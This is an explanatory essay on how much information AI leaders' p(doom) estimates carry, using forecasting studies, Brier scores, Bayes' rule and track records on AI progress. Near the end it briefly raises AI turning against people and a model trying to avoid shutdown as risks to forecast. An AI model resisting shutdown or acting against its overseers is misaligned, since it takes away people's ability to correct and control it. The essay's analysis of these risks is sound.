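Forecasters usually persuade skeptics by counting similar past events, as a car insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. For AI extinction, people have suggested counting animal extinctions, upheavals like the industrial revolution, or accidents that killed many people. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but only for current technology, and people are worried about future systems.

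A forecaster can also reason from a model. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how big an impact would darken the sky enough to ruin agriculture. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies behave, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

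An excellent track record on elections would not make anyone believe a forecaster's prediction about aliens, and ordinary scoring barely detects exaggerated small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore still have a superb record.

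People's estimates differ widely when they have no past cases, model or relevant record to base them on. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero, even after months of trying to persuade one another.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger's p(doom) of "more than 10%" revived the argument over whether such figures carry information. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that a famous expert's figure rests on reputation, not data. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic gives a probability, people assume it is backed by expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID could study earlier outbreaks, but AI researchers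 have no comparable evidence about extinction. Gold wants them to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number.

Harford doubts that even an accurate number would be much use. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously considered whether customers would want it in mainframes or laptops. A correct p(doom) could likewise leave a government unsure which danger to prepare for.

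These critics are right that the figures are not measurements. Geoffrey Hinton agrees, and Harford quotes him telling the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". But Narayanan and Kapoor mainly conclude that a state needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts what people may do. They don't object to companies or individuals using the forecasts. A reader can accept all this and still wonder whether Hubinger's remark is a reason to worry more.

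### The guess behind the words

A statement about risk still involves a guess even if it gives no number. Gold writes that AI "poses serious risks", and Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Readers will attach very different numbers to "serious" and "likely". One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could be confident about the effect of restrictions if nobody can estimate the risk. A footnote in the essay partly answers this by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That may be a good rule for legislators, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the size of the risk.

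The objection that AI extinction is unique is also less decisive than it sounds. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that some scholars consider every event unique in some way, depending on which events one groups it with. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they and the forecasters disagree about whether human judgment is still useful for an event so unlike anything people have seen.

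*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether forecasts about international politics become less accurate when each is rounded to the middle of a broad category, as though the forecaster had used a phrase instead of a number. It used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

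They measured accuracy mainly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Their example is a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2018. If he had, the score would have been (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16. He stayed, so it was (0 − 0.60)² = 0.36. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% always gets 0.25.

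The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes 10% and says so expects a score of 0.10 × 0.81 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.09. Saying 25% to sound more alarming would worsen the expected score to about 0.11, and saying 0% to sound reassuring would worsen it to 0.10.

The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became after rounding.

| Forecasters | Seven official American phrases | Three levels (low, medium, high) | Two levels (likely or unlikely) |
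|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original scores were close to zero, so even a small increase is a large percentage. Still, rounding reduced accuracy most for the most knowledgeable forecasters. Using the seven official phrases reduced accuracy very little on average, but Friedman and colleagues assumed that readers know the official ranges and pick the midpoint. Most real readers don't, so the true loss from using words is probably larger.

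### From 76 days to the end of the century

Forecasters made these predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, and none of the questions ran for several years. They also got regular feedback, which is impossible for forecasts of extinction. An hour of training in probability helped people make finer distinctions, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference. Such short training would be practical for busy executives, but the evidence that it works comes from questions settled within months.

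Evidence on whether precision helps is mixed for the small probabilities that matter most for AI. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all forecasts below about 14% to the middle of that range, the typical question's score improved by 0.5%, but the average score got 3.4% worse. Some ordinary forecasters had evidently been too sure that things wouldn't happen. For superforecasters, the same rounding made the average score 86% worse. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) reported Friedman's remark that precision helped most with very rare events. These results support that remark much more strongly for superforecasters than for forecasters as a whole.

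Rounding a probability destroys information only if the probability contained some. The study shows that political forecasters' probabilities did, but nobody has shown this for forecasts of AI extinction. Its results are therefore a good reason to ask a leader for a number instead of a phrase, since a phrase can only blur whatever the leader knows, but they are not a reason to trust the number.

A listener can also ask how much evidence the number rests on. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests splitting an estimate into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, with no ignorance, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which is almost all ignorance. Both come to 25% because a quarter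 of the evidence, however little there is, points to catastrophe.

Lohn proposes that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against it. A government still needs an estimate of the overall risk to decide what to do, but the two answers show how stable an estimate such as 25% is. An expert who has little evidence either way should change it drastically after one good experiment, while an expert who has a lot should hardly change it.

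### How far one remark should move a reader

A weakly grounded opinion can still carry a little information. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the remark if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the remark if it isn't)

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a leader would express worry if catastrophe is coming, divided by the chance that the leader would do so if it isn't. Suppose a reader gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance, which is odds of 1 to 19. The reader thinks a leader who sees a company's unpublished research would have a 45% chance of expressing worry if catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 45/30 = 1.5, so the new odds are 1.5 to 19, or 7.3%. If the leader would say the same thing either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader stays at 5%.

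Adopting Dario Amodei's 25% would be a much bigger step. A reader who starts at 5% would have to think his remark is more than six times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that isn't. Probably few people who repeat his figure have considered whether they believe that.

The reader has to guess the 45% and the 30%, so the objection that everything here is guesswork still stands. But Bayes' rule shows that the disagreement is about the ratio of the two numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters have no special knowledge about AI extinction, which implies a ratio close to 1. Someone who suspects that Hubinger has seen alarming results in unreleased models would choose a higher ratio. If Hubinger published those results, readers could judge them directly, and his opinion would add little.

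A leader who repeats an earlier estimate provides little new evidence. Amodei, for example, would probably say 25% again next month whatever his company's latest experiments had found. A change to 10% or 50% would be more informative, especially if he explained it.

### Publicity, investors and lawsuits

Many critics think AI leaders have selfish reasons to talk about extinction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that such talk diverts attention from data centers and AI weapons while executives get very rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed. Shendruk adds that the fear of extinction may affect who gets to regulate AI. A company could benefit if new rules were too expensive for its smaller rivals, and saying that its product might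 end the world makes the product sound powerful.

But leaders also have reasons to keep quiet. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reports that Hubinger's post could complicate Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The nonprofits suing the AI companies have quoted Amodei's 25% in their complaint, and company lawyers who read it will probably advise executives to say less.

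These two pressures have different effects on what a reader learns. In the table, the chances that a leader is privately worried are still 45% and 30%, as in the earlier example, and only who speaks up changes. The reader starts at 5%.

| Who warns the public | Likelihood ratio of a warning | After a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worried leaders and nobody else | 1.5 | 7.3% | 4.0% |
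| All worried leaders, plus half of the others for publicity | 1.12 | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Half of the worried leaders, because the rest fear investors or lawsuits | 1.5 | 7.3% | 4.6% |
| Everyone | 1 | 5% | Nobody is silent |

Insincere warnings make every warning less informative, because the listener can't tell which ones are real. Fear of investors doesn't make the remaining warnings any more informative. Instead, it makes silence less reassuring. (The exception is if only the most alarmed leaders dare to speak, and extreme alarm is a better sign of danger than ordinary worry.)

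A warning is harder to dismiss as publicity when the speaker gives something up to make it. According to Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic specifically to alert the public. A reader who had suspected him of seeking attention for the company might take the resignation as evidence that he believes what he says, and raise their estimate of the risk from 5.5% to 7.3%. In this example, further evidence of his sincerity could not raise the estimate above 7.3%, because people can be sincerely worried when there is no danger.

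The dates also count against the idea that the industry invented the danger to sell its products. Shane Legg gave his "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011, long before anyone was selling chatbots, and Hinton has issued most of his warnings since leaving Google in 2023. People outside companies can still want attention. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods didn't work especially well but who built a reputation by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true.

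### Ten leaders who read each other's posts

Ten leaders' warnings should move a reader further than one warning only if the leaders have separate evidence. Suppose one warning multiplies the reader's odds by 1.5, raising a probability of 5% to 7.3%. If each leader has separate evidence, ten warnings raise it to 75%. If nine of them are worried only because they trust the tenth, there is still one piece of evidence, and the probability should rise only to 7.3%.

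AI leaders are probably closer to the second case. They read the same papers, and many have worked at the same few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that stating a high p(doom) can show commitment among people who work on AI safety. They also expect published medians to anchor later forecasts. Estimates could then converge each year without anyone learning anything new about AI.

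Hinton's public estimate is 10% to 20%, which he lowered from more than 50% to allow for people who disagree with him. Anyone who averages it with those people's estimates counts their views twice.

Averaging people's estimates helps less when they share the same errors. If everyone's errors are about equally large, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, then averaging n people's estimates is as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the 39 people in Wikipedia's table are equivalent to 39/20, or 1.95, independent people, and adding a thousand more would not raise that number above two.

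Shendruk goes further and says that combining baseless numbers just produces another baseless number. That isn't true of forecasting in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found that, on the tournament questions settled so far, the group's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. Averaging cancels errors in different directions but not a bias that everyone shares, and nobody knows how much of the error in extinction estimates comes from shared bias.

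### Why ten safe years would settle very little

Outcomes are a poor way to judge forecasts of extinction, partly because nobody might be left to check them. If humanity survives the next decade, a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and a forecast of 0.5% gets 0.000025, where lower is better. Anyone alive to compare the forecasts will always find that the lower one scored better, even if the true risk was 10%.

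People who survive the ten years should conclude little about which forecast was right. The chance of ten safe years is 90% if the 10% forecast is right and 99.5% if the 0.5% forecast is right. By Bayes' rule, survival therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the higher forecast by 0.90/0.995, or about 0.905. A reader who had considered the two forecasts equally credible would now give the higher one a probability of 47.5% instead of 50%.

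If both forecasts also applied to every later decade, it would take about 300 years of survival to bring the odds to 20 to 1 against the higher one. So if everyone is still alive in September 2036, people will have learned very little about whether Hubinger's estimate was reasonable.

Narayanan and Kapoor think scoring rules also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, an alternative to the Brier score, anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of their range. They specify in a footnote that the best choice is the mean of the range. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The mean is about 3.4%, far above the middle value of 0.1%. It is still the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it includes the one-in-three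 chance that the risk is 10%.

### Who was right about AI progress

The same leaders also make predictions that others can check within a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor support such forecasts, as long as the outcome is well defined. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

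In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and that AI experts had made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who expected whatever leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well.

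| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve an open math problem such as a Millennium Prize problem? | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on the FrontierMath test at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |

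Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the best forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. AI did solve one, so their Brier score on that question was 0.95², or about 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict such a result, which he did in July 2025.

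Other comparisons are less favorable to the leaders. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by August 2026 and marked four as missed, including claims by Hinton, Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. This doesn't necessarily contradict Todd, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss on the ledger but only slightly optimistic by his standard. Five predictions, chosen because they drew attention, are also a very small sample.

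Forecasters did not always underestimate AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 points.

Even if Todd is right that company leaders have been the best guides to the speed of AI, the tournament gives little support for trusting their p(doom) figures more. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

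The tournament also suggests that some of the people who were right about AI may have been lucky. Experts expected faster progress on AI than superforecasters did, and were closer to the truth. For example, they gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while superforecasters gave it 2.3%. But experts also expected faster progress on climate technology, and were further from the truth. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps people tend to be optimistic about their own field, and that optimism happened to be right for AI.

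Skill at predicting AI progress would help with only part of a p(doom) estimate. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 1% chance if progress is slow and a 5% chance if it is rapid. Someone who trusts those figures, and is persuaded by the leaders' record to expect rapid progress instead of slow, should therefore go from 1% to 5%. That is a large change, but most of the disagreement between a 5% estimate and a 50% one is about whether very capable AI would turn against people and whether anyone could stop it. Revenue and math scores provide almost no evidence about either question. A leader's record of predicting dangerous behavior, such as whether the next model will try to avoid shutdown, would be more relevant, but few leaders have published forecasts that could be used to start such a record.
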